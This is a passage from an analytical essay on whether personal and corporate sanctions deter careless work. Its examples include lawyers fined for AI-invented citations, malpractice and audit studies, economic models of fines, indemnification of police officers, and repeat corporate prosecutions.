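A lawyer's penalty also depends on how the lawyer responds once the error is found. Feldman (2026), in *After the Hallucination*, reviewed 100 recent cases and found that the seriousness of the error set the baseline, while candour, delay, concealment and blame-shifting often affected how severe the consequences were. In one appeal, the court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had accepted responsibility. Leniency for candour gets false citations corrected quickly, but it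 also weakens the incentive to check them beforehand, because lawyers who expect leniency for a prompt apology have less to fear from the original mistake.

### Lawyers who did it twice

A sanction can fail to deter even the lawyer who received it. In 2025, Raja Rajan, a lawyer with nearly 40 years in practice, paid $2,500 for relying on AI in two motions, and the judge also ordered him to take classes. About a year later, he filed another brief with false citations. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A federal judge sanctioned a Cherry Hill attorney for filing a brief* (2026) reported that he had been short of time, so he had one chatbot write the brief and another check the citations. Opposing counsel found six that were false. Rajan asked for a "modest deterrent penalty" of $950, but the judge fined him $5,000, according to Bloomberg Law's *New Jersey Lawyer Fined $5,000 for Second Misuse of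 AI* (2026).

The judge warned other lawyers that "it will be your name and license on the line". She said she would refer Rajan to the disciplinary board if he offended a third time. So after two offences his licence was still not directly at risk, and he had paid a total of $7,500. Rajan predicted that such sanctions would not deter everyone.

A New York judge concluded that a lawyer who kept filing false citations "has not, and apparently cannot, learn from his mistakes", according to Moreno (2026) in *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes*. As a sanction, she decided the case against his client, who was defending against a trademark claim. In October 2026 she also ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the problem, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. The client, who had not signed the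 filings, may have borne the heaviest part of the penalty.

*Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) describes courts raising sanctions because they found that earlier, lighter ones had not deterred the conduct. But judges see only the lawyers whom the threat failed to deter, not those who read about Mata and started checking their citations. Repeat offenders therefore show only that a fine of a few thousand dollars and a class do not work on everyone.

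### Why the counts cannot settle whether sanctions work

To judge whether sanctions deter lawyers, one would need to know what share of AI-assisted filings contain an invented case, and how that share changes as sanctions become more severe. The database counts the filings that contain invented cases but not the total number of AI-assisted filings. Court records also don't show when a lawyer finds a fake citation and deletes it before filing.

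The use of AI in court filings has certainly grown. In *Pro Se Automation*, a study of people who represent themselves, Shah and Levy ran detection software on 1,600 complaints from American federal courts. The share flagged as containing AI-generated text was 1.0% in 2023, 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18.0% in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork*. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* calls detection software a suspect method, so the exact shares are doubtful, though few people would dispute the increase.

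Greater use of AI explains only part of the growth in cases. The flagged share rose about fivefold between 2024 and early 2026, while the monthly number of American cases in the database rose more than thirtyfold. Better detection probably explains much of the difference. In 2023 few opposing lawyers thought to check whether a cited precedent existed. Many now do, some with automated checkers, including one that Charlotin built. He also started the database only in April 2025, so he had to find earlier cases retrospectively and may have missed more of them.

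Most of the people in the database have no law licence to lose. Langham attributed 405 of the American cases from 2026 to people representing themselves and 256 to lawyers. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a similar list in Britain. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) attributes 64% of the list's first 100 entries to people without a lawyer and 18% to lawyers or law firms. Lee warns that these shares are not error rates, because nobody knows how many filings each group made with AI.

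Self-represented people are a rough comparison group for lawyers. From 2025 to the first seven months of 2026, their monthly rate of cases rose by a factor of about 2.3, and the lawyers' rate by about 2.2. If the threat to their licences had increasingly deterred lawyers, their rate might have risen more slowly. But the comparison is weak evidence, because lawyers may have taken up AI faster, and judges can also fine self-represented people or dismiss their claims.

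The number of cases began to fall in 2026. Robert gives 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin largely attributes the fall to better AI tools. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) casts some doubt on that. It reports that citation errors did not fall consistently across eight generations of ChatGPT models, and that GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best version from mid-2024. However, GPT-5.1 dates from November 2025, so the comparison leaves out the models lawyers have used for most of 2026. Fear of sanctions may also have contributed. Nobody can separate the two causes with these data, just as nobody could take the earlier rise as proof that sanctions had failed.

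American courts do not report their AI-related sanctions centrally. Bloomberg Law's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* lists questions this leaves open, including whether larger sanctions deter offenders. Researchers could test deterrence directly, because filings are public and software can check whether a cited case exists. They could draw random samples of filings from courts with strict and lenient judges and compare how often those filings cite nonexistent cases.

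### Malpractice liability and the quality of care

The evidence on doctors is older and much better. American states have changed their malpractice laws at different times, so researchers can compare hospitals where the threat of a lawsuit fell with those where it did not. Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, cite data showing that 31% of American physicians have been sued at some point, although over 70% of the cases ended without a payment.

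*Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020), published in the medical journal JAMA, reviews 37 studies of whether doctors and hospitals under greater malpractice risk provide better care. The studies assessed risk using measures such as insurance premiums, numbers of paid claims and changes in state law. Some examined more than one outcome.

| Outcome | Studies | No association with liability risk | Some or limited evidence of one |
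|---|---|---|---|
| Births (such as injuries and newborn health scores) | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths outside obstetrics | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures (such as safety indicators and patient satisfaction) | 12 | 7 | 5 |

Mello and colleagues concluded that greater liability, at least in its current form, was not associated with better care. Sage and Underhill (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, an editorial in the same issue, accepted the conclusion but pointed to weaknesses in the underlying studies. Twenty-one of the 37 studies measured liability risk at least partly by claims or insurance costs. Careless doctors attract more claims, so the bad care that caused the claims could hide any improvement from liability. Studies of changes in the law avoid this problem, but doctors often don't know their state's law, let alone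 that it has changed.

Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, reached the opposite result by studying five states, including Texas and Florida, that capped damages for pain and suffering and other non-financial harm to patients between 2003 and 2005. They compared changes in hospital safety in these states with changes over the same years in states that adopted no cap, using hospital billing records to identify a set of preventable injuries. The law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom, reviewing an earlier version of the paper for Jotwell, reported that there were 26 comparison states and that such injuries rose by 10% to 15% after the caps.

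The two results conflict less than they appear to. More than half of the studies that Mello and colleagues reviewed looked at deaths, and Zabinski and Black found the increase only in certain non-fatal injuries. The deterioration was also gradual, so studies of the first year or two after a reform could have missed it. The increase itself is less certain because billing records leave out many injuries, and something else may have changed in the five states around the same time.

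Other work on damage caps favours Mello's side. Courtemanche and Garuccio reviewed over 100 pieces of evidence on malpractice reform and concluded that caps on non-financial damages generally did not make patients' outcomes worse. A hospital association funded their review, and they acknowledge that a finding of no effect may only mean a study was too imprecise to detect one. Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality*, also found no decline in quality after caps, but they found signs that treatment improved when states raised the clinical standard required by law. The clinical standard doctors must meet may therefore matter more than how much a patient can win, which would fit the laboratory finding that the effect of accountability depends on what people must answer for.

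All this evidence concerns a weakened form of individual liability. According to Engstrom, only around 2% of negligently injured patients sue, and one in six sound claims gets no payment. Fewer than 2% of negligent injuries therefore lead to compensation. Insurers usually pay this compensation, and a doctor's premium seldom depends on their own record. So we cannot infer from the lack of a clear effect on quality what would happen if careless professionals reliably paid for their errors themselves.

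Even diluted liability changes what doctors do. Courtemanche and Garuccio describe a study by Frakes and Gruber of American military hospitals, where doctors ordered fewer diagnostic procedures for active-duty patients, who cannot sue. Extra tests are the classic form of defensive medicine, in which doctors provide services mainly to protect themselves against a lawsuit. Malpractice law affects the quantity of care more clearly than the quality. An employer that makes its reviewers personally liable should expect a similar effect, such as reviewers requesting more documents from every applicant.

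### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

A doctor who uses an AI system has to consider how a jury would view following or rejecting its advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 American adults a short account of a patient harmed by a drug treatment. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When the AI had recommended unusual care, a doctor who rejected the advice and gave standard care got no comparable protection.

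In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked more than 1,300 American adults to act as jurors in a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. Some read that the radiologist had used no AI, others that an AI had also missed the problem, and others that the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed.

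In the brain bleed case, about 56% of participants sided with the patient when there was no AI, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and 73% when the AI had caught it. In the cancer case, the figures were about 65%, 64% and 79%. Overruling an AI that turned out to be right therefore made losing the lawsuit considerably more likely, while an AI that agreed gave little or no protection. Participants were more forgiving when they learned how often the AI raised false alarms.

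These verdicts give radiologists a strong reason to accept an AI's alarms. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans that look clean to the radiologist, and it is right about five of them. If the radiologist overrules every alarm, five patients are missed, and any of them may sue and cite the alarm as evidence. Accepting every alarm sends 95 healthy patients for further tests, but hardly anyone sues over an unnecessary scan. Ozer and colleagues described the same danger for public officials, though here the blame has been measured. The verdicts give radiologists no similar incentive to look for problems when the AI flags nothing, so they may do little to reduce omission errors.

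The order in which the radiologist works may change the incentive. In a 2026 follow-up, Bernstein's group described a radiologist who dismissed an AI's correct warning of a brain bleed. About three-quarters of participants found against the radiologist who had read the scan only once, with the AI's result available. Just over half did so when the radiologist had read the scan first unaided and then again with the AI. Jurors who reward an independent first reading are applying a kind of process accountability, and they give hospitals a reason to require and record one. But reading every scan twice uses up some of the time the AI was supposed to save.

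Participants in these experiments read a short account and decided alone, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides and deliberate together. Most malpractice claims never reach a jury. But doctors respond to the liability they perceive, so a radiologist who has heard about these results may start deferring to alarms long before a verdict confirms them.

### Audit partners who sign by name

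An auditor checks whether a company's published accounts give a fair picture of its finances. The audit firm issues the report, but one partner leads the work and makes the final judgements. In Britain the report used to carry only the firm's signature. For financial years starting from April 2008, the Companies Act 2006 requires the responsible partner to sign in their own name, on the firm's behalf. Under the Act, signing does not add to the partner's civil liability, so the change comes close to isolating the effect of public naming.

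*Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Audit Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) compared the accounts of British companies before and after the signature rule took effect. One of its measures was abnormal accruals. Accruals are the part of a company's profit that has not yet arrived as cash, such as unpaid invoices, and they are abnormal when they differ from the amount expected from the company's sales and assets. Large abnormal accruals can be a sign that managers have distorted the figures and the auditor has allowed it.

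After the rule took effect, abnormal accruals fell and fewer companies just met an earnings target. Auditors qualified their reports more often, meaning they stated reservations about the accounts, and share prices responded more closely to reported earnings. Audit fees also rose, which suggests that partners did more work or charged for the added exposure. Because the rule began during the financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be careful, Carcello and Li also compared the British companies with companies the rule did not affect, and the improvement remained.

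The United States took a milder approach. Since the end of January 2017, audit firms have had to name the lead partner of each public company audit, but the partner does not have to sign the audit report personally. Firms file the name with the regulator, which publishes it in a searchable database. In *What's in a Name?* (2019), Cunningham, Li and colleagues compared companies affected by this rule with several control groups, before and after it took effect. They found little evidence of an immediate change in audit quality or fees.

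The simplest explanation for the different results is that signing a report affects a partner more than being named in a database. Signing may make a partner feel responsible in a way that a form completed by the firm does not. Alternatively, American partners may have had less room to improve, since they already faced regular inspections and frequent shareholder lawsuits. Cunningham and colleagues also had only early data. Investors and clients might need several years to learn which partners' audits go wrong, and a partner's reputation would not suffer until they did.

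In both countries the firm and the regulator already knew who had led each audit and could punish that partner. Naming the partner publicly let investors, journalists and potential clients find out too. The British result suggests that this publicity can improve work even when the legal penalties stay the same. But neither study shows what happens when people become liable for the first time, as most loan officers and benefits staff would.

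### A visible error, a traceable signer and a licence to lose

Liability can affect these professionals because their errors can come to light, a record links each piece of work to a person, and that person needs a licence to keep practising. The professions differ most in how often errors come to light. Anyone can expose an invented citation within minutes, but most patients injured by negligence never sue, and a bad audit may be discovered only when the company collapses. Malpractice law has only a small effect on the quality of care, perhaps partly because doctors seldom face consequences for their errors and sometimes face them when they have done nothing wrong.

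These three conditions are usually missing when a loan officer reviews an AI's refusals. The applicant rarely learns that the refusal was a mistake. The file may show that someone approved the output, but not who looked at what. An officer who loses the job can generally take a similar one elsewhere, because no professional body can stop them. A lender could supply the first two conditions itself by rechecking a random sample of refusals and logging which reviewer handled each case, but only a legislature or regulator can create a licence that the officer could lose.

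## Why a fine on the company may not reach the person who decides

Where no licence exists, the law can still fine the lender and rely on it to make its loan officers careful. Whether that works depends on how much the threat of a fine affects the person handling the case.

Economists usually treat deterrence as a comparison of costs. Taking care pays when

cost of care < (p₀ − p₁) × S

where S is the size of the sanction, p₀ the chance of incurring it without care and p₁ the chance with care. Both probabilities include the chance that somebody discovers the harm. Suppose a lender could spend £200,000 a year rechecking refusals, and that this would lower its yearly chance of a fine from 10% to 4%. The rechecking pays for itself only if the fine would exceed about £3.3 million.

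The loan officer makes the same comparison with different stakes. A £5 million fine gives the lender good reason to want careful work, but the officer won't pay any of it. The officer weighs the risk of losing a bonus or a job against the effort of opening one more file at the end of a long day.

### What a company can take from its staff

Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, use a numerical example to show how this gap can make a corporate fine ineffective. An employee's work can cause an accident that does $500,000 of harm. The chance of an accident in a given year is 4% without care and 1% with it. Taking care costs the employee $2,000 in effort and lowers the expected harm from $20,000 to $5,000, so it is worth taking.

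The company is strictly liable, which means that it pays the full $500,000 after any accident, however careful its staff were. It cannot see whether the employee takes care, only whether an accident happens, and the worst it can do then is withhold the year's wage. The employee will accept the job only if it is worth $30,000 a year after the cost of care. A careful employee collects the wage 99% of the time, so the wage w has to satisfy

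0.99w − $2,000 = $30,000

which gives $32,323. But an employee on that wage who takes no care can expect 0.96 × $32,323, or $31,030, and comes out $1,030 ahead. In terms of the deterrence condition, care saves the employee 3% of $32,323, about $970, and costs $2,000.

Now suppose the state fines the employee $100,000 after an accident, out of savings that the company could not reach. The wage rises to $33,333 to make up for the 1% risk of the fine. A careful employee still ends up with $30,000, while a careless one can expect 0.96 × $33,333 − 0.04 × $100,000, or $28,000, so the employee is now better off being careful. By the same arithmetic, any fine above $34,000 would have been enough to make care the better choice.

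| | Company alone liable, for $500,000 | Employee's fine $100,000, company's liability $500,000 | Employee's fine $100,000, company's liability $400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee takes care | No | Yes | Yes |
| Expected pay | $30,000 | $33,000 | $33,000 |
| Expected damages | $20,000 | $5,000 | $4,000 |
| Company's total cost | $50,000 | $38,000 | $37,000 |

Polinsky and Shavell would cut the company's liability to $400,000 because the company already bears the employee's fine through $1,000 of extra pay. The true cost of a year's output is $37,000: $30,000 for the work, $2,000 for care and $5,000 of expected harm. A company that also paid the full $500,000 would have costs of $38,000, so it would charge too much and customers would buy too little. The company would still prefer that its staff face fines, because its costs fall by at least $12,000 when they do.

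A larger corporate fine would be a poor substitute for individual liability. The company already wants its employee to take care, and a larger fine doesn't increase what it can take from the employee. The company could raise the wage so that the employee had more to lose. Shavell's *The Optimal Level of Corporate Liability* illustrates this with a nuclear plant operator who gets $70,000 for a job with a market wage of $50,000. In the 1993 example, the wage would have to reach $66,667, adding $36,000 to expected pay to save $15,000 in expected damages. The company would consider this only if its liability for an accident exceeded $1.2 million.

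The result depends on two assumptions, one of which is that the state can take more from the employee than the company can. Polinsky and Shavell argue that this holds because a person who faces jail for not paying a fine will borrow from relatives to pay it, while a company suing for damages has to find the employee's assets itself. They also prove that if the state can't take more than the company can, fining the employee adds nothing.

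The other assumption is that the company cannot observe care. If it could dock slightly more than $2,000 from anyone who skipped the checks, whether or not an accident occurred, a corporate fine would be enough to make it do so. Investigating only after accidents and sparing the careful would not work, because a 4% chance of losing about $32,000 is an expected loss of only $1,280, less than the $2,000 needed. An employer that logs which documents its reviewers open comes closer to observing care continuously than most employers did in 1993. But it cannot tell from the log whether a reviewer thought about the document, so the case for a personal sanction is strongest where the care that matters is mental effort.

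### Negligence for employees, strict liability for companies

The employee in the example faces strict liability, a fine after every accident even if they took care. Polinsky and Shavell prefer a negligence rule for employees, under which they pay only if they took less care than the law requires. In the example, taking care lowers the expected fine from $4,000 to $1,000 under strict liability and to nothing under negligence. Because care reduces the expected fine by more under negligence, a smaller fine is enough, about $25,800 instead of $34,000.

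They keep strict liability for the company. If it paid only for negligence, it would pay nothing for the accidents that careful staff still cause. Its prices would then leave out $5,000 of expected harm per employee each year, so customers would buy too much of a product that harms other people. Careful employees pay no fines under the negligence rule, so there are no fines to subtract from the company's liability, which should be the full $500,000.

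A negligence rule works only if courts can tell whether an employee took care. If courts make mistakes, people will check more than is sensible, much as some doctors order unnecessary tests, or avoid useful work that might expose them to blame. A negligence rule for people who review AI outputs would therefore have to define what counts as a careful review.

### Fines too large to pay

Fines can fail to deter a company even when it has full control over its staff. In *No Soul to Damn*, Coffee (1981) pointed out that a fine large enough to deter may exceed everything the company owns, a problem he called the deterrence trap. Suppose a company worth $10 million can gain $1 million by breaking the law, with an 8% chance of detection. The fine has to exceed $12.5 million before the expected penalty outweighs the gain. But the company can't pay more than $10 million, so a larger fine is no more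 of a threat.

The trap applies to companies that are small relative to what they can gain, and to offences that seldom come to light, such as wrongful loan refusals. A large bank could pay almost any fine a regulator would impose for badly reviewed loan refusals, but a start-up that sells automated credit decisions might not be able to.

Coffee also traced who pays for a corporate fine. Shareholders lose first, then bondholders, whose investment becomes riskier. If the fine is large enough to cause a financial crisis, junior staff lose their jobs, and where competition is weak, customers pay higher prices. Judges know this and are reluctant to impose large fines. After the electrical equipment price-fixing conspiracy of the 1950s, the average fine per company was $16,550, and the largest, General Electric's, was less than 0.3% of its net profit for the year.

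Managers inside a company may also face different risks from the company's. In Coffee's example, an illegal shortcut carries a 40% risk of detection, which is too high for the company to want it. But a manager who doesn't take the shortcut has a 50% chance of being dismissed for missing a profit target. Likewise, the head of a loans department who must clear a backlog by Friday may tell reviewers to stop opening files, however much the bank could lose. A larger fine changes the manager's choice only if senior management responds by changing the target.

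Coffee still saw reasons to punish the company as well as the manager. Prosecutors can use the same evidence against both, and each has a reason to provide evidence against the other in return for leniency.

### Fines that discourage a company from looking

Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, identify a different problem with strict corporate liability. They distinguish prevention, such as locking a medicine cabinet or changing how bonuses work, from policing, which means monitoring staff, investigating suspicions and reporting the findings. Strict liability encourages prevention but can discourage policing, because policing deters some misconduct but also produces evidence of the rest, for which the company must pay.

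In one example, five employees break the rules if the company does not monitor them, and the authorities detect each offence with a probability of one in five. The company's expected fines are 5 × 1/5 × F, or F, where F is the fine for one offence. If the company does monitor, only three employees break the rules, but the probability of detection rises to one half. Expected fines are then 3 × 1/2 × F, or 1.5F, and the company has also paid for the monitoring. Raising F widens this gap and so gives the company even less reason to monitor.

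Monitoring can also lower the company's expected fines. If monitoring had cut the offences to two and raised the chance of detection to only one in three, expected fines would have fallen to two-thirds of F. But the company would have saved a third of F by preventing three offences, much less than the harm they would have done to society, so it would still monitor too little.

This is a problem for proposals that lenders recheck a random sample of their refusals, because checking can create evidence against the lender that would not otherwise exist. If the sample turns up 400 wrongful refusals, the lender has a list of 400 possible claims that a regulator can demand to see.

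Arlen and Kraakman's remedy is to reward the company for monitoring its staff. Suppose the law fines a company for each detected offence only if it failed to monitor, and sets the fine at twice the cost of monitoring. In the example, a company that does not monitor expects to pay twice as much as one that does. The rule also makes the company's warnings to staff more believable, because employees can see that it has a reason to carry them out. But a company that monitored would pay nothing for the harm its staff still caused. Arlen and Kraakman therefore favour a mixed rule, with a heavy fine for companies that do not monitor and report, and a lower one for those that do. The lower fine equals the harm divided by the probability of detection.

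Under a mixed rule, somebody has to decide how much monitoring is enough, and a company may only pretend to monitor to satisfy the regulator. Arlen and Kraakman accept that courts will make mistakes, but they think even a badly specified duty to monitor will produce some monitoring, where strict liability might produce none.

Very severe penalties can also weaken monitoring. *Corporate Crime and Deterrence* (Hamdani and Klement, 2008) starts with the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after a 2002 conviction for destroying documents about its client Enron. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later. If one conviction destroys a firm, monitoring that reduces misconduct without ending it may hardly improve the firm's chances of survival. Suppose a firm has ten serious violations a year, each with an independent 30% chance of leading to a conviction. The chance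 of at least one conviction is 97%. If the firm halves the number of violations, the chance falls only to 83%. A moderate fine for each violation would reward the same effort by halving the amount the firm expects to pay.

### People who cannot pay, and people who don't have to

Personal fines are also limited by what the person owns. Polinsky and Shavell mention the captain of a supertanker, who can cause hundreds of millions of dollars of damage but whose savings are a tiny fraction of that. In their numerical example, a $34,000 fine was enough because the employee either took care or didn't. In their general model, the employee can take more or less care. Under strict liability, they will take the right amount only if an accident costs them as much as it costs everyone else. For a harm of $1 million, with typical figures for pay and care, the employee would need $939,000 in assets that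 the company could collect.

The limit on what a person can pay matters more for managers than for reviewers. A loan officer who wrongly refuses one applicant may do a few hundred pounds of harm, which the officer could pay. A manager who approves a faulty system that costs 50,000 applicants £500 each has caused £25 million of harm. The state cannot easily make up for rarely detecting wrongdoing by imposing enormous fines, partly because people cannot pay them and partly because, as Arlen and Kraakman note, a likely small penalty seems to deter people more than an unlikely large one.

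Many employees who could afford a personal fine never have to pay it, because their employer pays it for them. This indemnification can completely remove the fine's effect. If the company in the worked example promised to repay the $100,000, the employee would again risk only the wage, and taking care would no longer be worthwhile. Extra pay for accepting the risk does not remove the incentive to take care, because the employee receives the same amount whether or not they are fined.

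A company that loses money when its staff are careless would not promise to repay their fines, but one that profits from their misconduct has good reason to. In the working paper *Targeting Employees for Corporate Crime and Forbidding Their Indemnification* (2005), Mullin and Snyder model a company that pays an employee to break the law for its benefit. If the company also repays the employee's fine, fining the employee amounts to fining the company.

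Mullin and Snyder found that banning companies from repaying their employees' fines is usually inefficient, because courts sometimes convict the innocent. Even honest companies then have to pay their staff more to accept a risk they cannot pass on, and this extra pay exceeds the expected fine by a larger percentage at honest companies than at criminal ones. For example, suppose an employee has $200,000, faces a $100,000 fine and has logarithmic utility, a common assumption in economics about how much people dislike risk. At an honest company with a 2% chance of a wrongful conviction, the expected fine is $2,000, but the employee needs about $2,740 of extra pay, or 37% more. At a criminal company with a 50% chance of conviction, the expected fine is $50,000 and the extra pay about $56,200, or 12% more.

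In the published version of their paper, *Should Firms be Allowed to Indemnify Their Employees for Sanctions?* (2009), Mullin and Snyder concluded that fining only the company is typically the more efficient deterrent. Their 2005 model has two main exceptions. Personal fines help when the company has too little money to pay an adequate fine, and so cannot reimburse its employees either, or when the personal fine is so large that the company would choose not to reimburse it. A ban on reimbursement is useful mainly to prosecutors, because offering an employee a smaller fine in return for evidence against the company only works if the employee would have to pay the fine personally.

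Indemnification also has a legitimate use. Employees are more willing to fight a baseless lawsuit when the company indemnifies them, and Mullin and Snyder argue in *Deterring Nuisance Suits through Employee Indemnification* (2010) that this discourages people from bringing such suits.

Mullin and Snyder's preference for corporate fines is compatible with Polinsky and Shavell's case for personal ones because they model different behaviour. A personal fine adds a deterrent when a reviewer approves files unread out of boredom, which costs the lender money and which the lender may be unable to stop. But when a manager cuts the review team from ten people to two, the lender saves money and may have ordered the cut. It can reimburse the manager for a personal fine and carry on, so fining the lender deters such cuts more directly.

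American companies normally cover their managers' legal costs, settlements and fines, and Delaware law gives them wide freedom to do so, either directly or through insurance. Mullin and Snyder cite a 2002 survey in which 98% of American companies with more than 500 shareholders had such insurance. State laws forbid cover for wilful crimes, but most settlements with the securities regulator involved no admission of wrongdoing, so the exclusion seldom applied to them. By 2003 the regulator had begun adding terms to some settlements that barred the defendant from seeking repayment.

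### Who pays when people sue the police

The clearest record of who actually pays comes from lawsuits against American police officers. People can sue an officer personally for violating their civil rights, and the Supreme Court has shaped the law on the assumption that officers pay out of their own pockets. In *Police Indemnification*, Schwartz (2014) tested this assumption by requesting payment records for 2006 to 2011 from 140 law enforcement agencies. She obtained usable answers from 44 of the 70 largest agencies and 37 of the 70 smaller ones.

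In the 44 large agencies, claimants won or settled about 9,225 civil rights cases. Officers paid something in fewer than 40 of them (0.41%), and their payments made up 0.02% of the more than $730 million that claimants received. In the smaller agencies, officers never paid anything. Courts also awarded over $3.9 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the individual, and officers paid none of it.

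New York accounted for most of the exceptions. Its officers contributed in 34 cases, with a median payment of $2,125, according to Route Fifty's *When Cops Violate Civil Rights, It's City Taxpayers Who Pay* (2014). The only one who paid a settlement in full, $16,500, was off duty when his dog attacked someone.

Governments paid even where law or policy forbade it, and even for officers they had disciplined, dismissed or prosecuted. Schwartz also found that some government lawyers used the threat of withholding indemnification to get smaller settlements or punitive awards, and that their employers then paid anyway. A law that makes reviewers or managers personally liable for AI-assisted decisions, and forbids their employers to pay, could have the same result unless somebody checks where the money comes from.

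Private employers may be less willing to cover their employees' liability, since shareholders could object as taxpayers rarely do. Schwartz's figures also measure payments and not conduct, although she cites studies in which the threat of a lawsuit had little effect on how officers behave. She also reports that scholars generally think governments have not done enough to control their officers, despite paying the claims against them, so the cost to governments did not make up for the missing personal threat. A public body that can pass its fines on to taxpayers may therefore need a sanction that falls on a particular person.

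### Sanctions an employer cannot take over

An employer can reimburse an employee for a financial penalty, but it cannot serve the employee's prison sentence or industry ban, or hold a licence for them. Dismissal is a weak threat if the employee can find a similar job, and a ban prevents that. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, withholding the wage fell short by $34,000. A ban that lowered the employee's earnings by $10,000 a year for four years would make up the difference, even if the employee had no savings to pay a fine. The employer could offer compensation for the ban, but it would have to replace years of income and could not restore the employee's career.

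Prison threatens even people who have neither savings nor much of a career to lose. Polinsky and Shavell support it where fines cannot produce enough care and the burden on society is small. Under a negligence rule that burden could be very small, because the threat alone could lead employees to meet the standard, and those who met it would not go to prison. In practice some people will fall short of the standard, and courts will wrongly convict others. Arlen and Kraakman add that prison is expensive, and that lawmakers have to keep the longest sentences for the worst crimes, which limits the sentence they can threaten for a careless review.

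Mullin and Snyder treat the risk of a mistaken sanction as a drawback of personal fines. That risk is greater for bans and prison, because insurance cannot restore a wrongly banned manager's career. Honest candidates will ask for more pay to accept that risk, or turn the job down. A regulator that relies on bans therefore needs stronger evidence of fault than one that imposes fines an employer may repay.

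## What corporate fines have achieved

A regulator can usually fine a company without proving which employee was at fault. In theory, the fine may change little inside the firm, for several reasons. But regulators have been fining companies for decades, and the companies' later conduct is a better guide to how often fines have little effect.

### Two kinds of deterrence and offences nobody counts

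A fine can deter the company that pays it (specific deterrence) and other companies that hear about it (general deterrence). Suppose a regulator fines one lender for carelessly refusing loans, and that lender changes nothing, but nine competitors start rechecking their own refusals. Someone who studied only the fined lender would conclude that the fine had failed.

Both effects are hard to measure because most corporate offences stay hidden. Lund and Sarin (2021), in *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, note that the American government publishes yearly figures on robbery and assault but none on corporate crime. They instead used banks' reports of suspicious activity by their own insiders, consumers' complaints about financial products, and whistleblowers' tips to the securities regulator. All three rose during the 2010s, while prosecutions of companies became rarer and fines grew until 2018.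 But these numbers also rise when people become more willing to report. A successful whistleblower can receive 10% to 30% of a large penalty, and Lund and Sarin accept that publicity about such rewards may explain part of the increase.

Careless companies are fined more often, so comparing fined companies with others can make fines look useless or even harmful. Comparing companies before and after a fine can overstate its effect. If regulators act after an unusually bad year, the next year will probably be better whatever they do.

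### Banks that took more risk after enforcement

Thornton, Altunbaş and Uymaz (2025), in *Financial misconduct and bank risk-taking* (Journal of Banking and Finance), tested whether action against US banks for misconduct was associated with greater risk-taking. According to the University of East Anglia, where two of them work, the data covered nearly 1,000 listed banks from 1998 to 2023 and included both class-action lawsuits and regulators' enforcement actions. The misconduct ranged from misrepresentation to weak controls against money laundering.

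Banks facing an action took more risk on several measures, and Uymaz said there "appears to be no deterrent effect". The link between actions and risk-taking could be markedly stronger for banks facing more than one action. It was also stronger at banks with powerful chief executives and weaker at those with larger and more independent boards.

The data don't establish that sanctions cause risk-taking. A chief executive who tolerates weak controls may also favor speculative lending, so the misconduct and the risk would share a cause other than the sanction. Regulators may also look hardest at banks that are already in trouble. Thornton and colleagues used statistical methods intended to correct for such problems, and their result held, but those methods rely on assumptions because regulators don't choose which banks to punish at random. Sanctions may still cause some of the risk-taking. Bangor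 University's *Stricter oversight needed as financial misconduct drives risk-taking in banking* suggests that penalties may use up a bank's resources or distract it from responsible lending.

The study also measured risk-taking, which is different from misconduct, since a bank can lend to riskier businesses and still treat every applicant lawfully. And if all banks behaved better because they knew regulators punish misconduct, comparing them would not reveal it. On risk, a small study found contrary evidence. Höhling (2025), a student thesis on 20 of the largest European and American banks, found that penalties led to higher capital ratios, a measure of the cushion against losses, with no increase in the risk of insolvency.

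### Companies that prosecutors charge again

Lund and Sarin also looked at repeat offending, which bears more directly on whether a fine changes conduct. They collected American federal prosecutions of listed companies from 2001 to 2018 and matched them to 272 parent companies, 51 of which (18.7%) faced more than one prosecution. The penalties below include repayments to victims and surrendered profits.

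| | Prosecuted once | Prosecuted more than once |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 221 | 51 |
| Average penalty | $122 million | $256 million |
| Penalty as a share of assets | 16.84% | 0.22% |
| Penalty as a share of revenue | 19.28% | 0.55% |
| Penalty as a share of market value | 19.67% | 0.42% |

Repeat offenders paid twice as much in dollars as other offenders but far less relative to their size, and their second and later penalties were an even smaller share of their assets. Lund and Sarin conclude that the largest companies can treat fines as a cost of doing business. They doubt that prosecutors could just increase the fines, since a penalty of 16% of Volkswagen's assets would have been about $81 billion. They prefer pursuing the individuals responsible, including executives who let the offences happen.

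Company size alone could produce much of this pattern. If every 10,000 employees generate an average of one prosecution per century, regardless of employer, a company with 10,000 staff has about a 1% chance of facing two or more prosecutions over 18 years, and a company with 200,000 staff has an 87% chance. Lund and Sarin acknowledge that large companies have more opportunities to offend and that prosecutors gain more fame from charging them. A few very small companies with ruinous fines may also have greatly raised the average penalty, which was 16.84% of assets.

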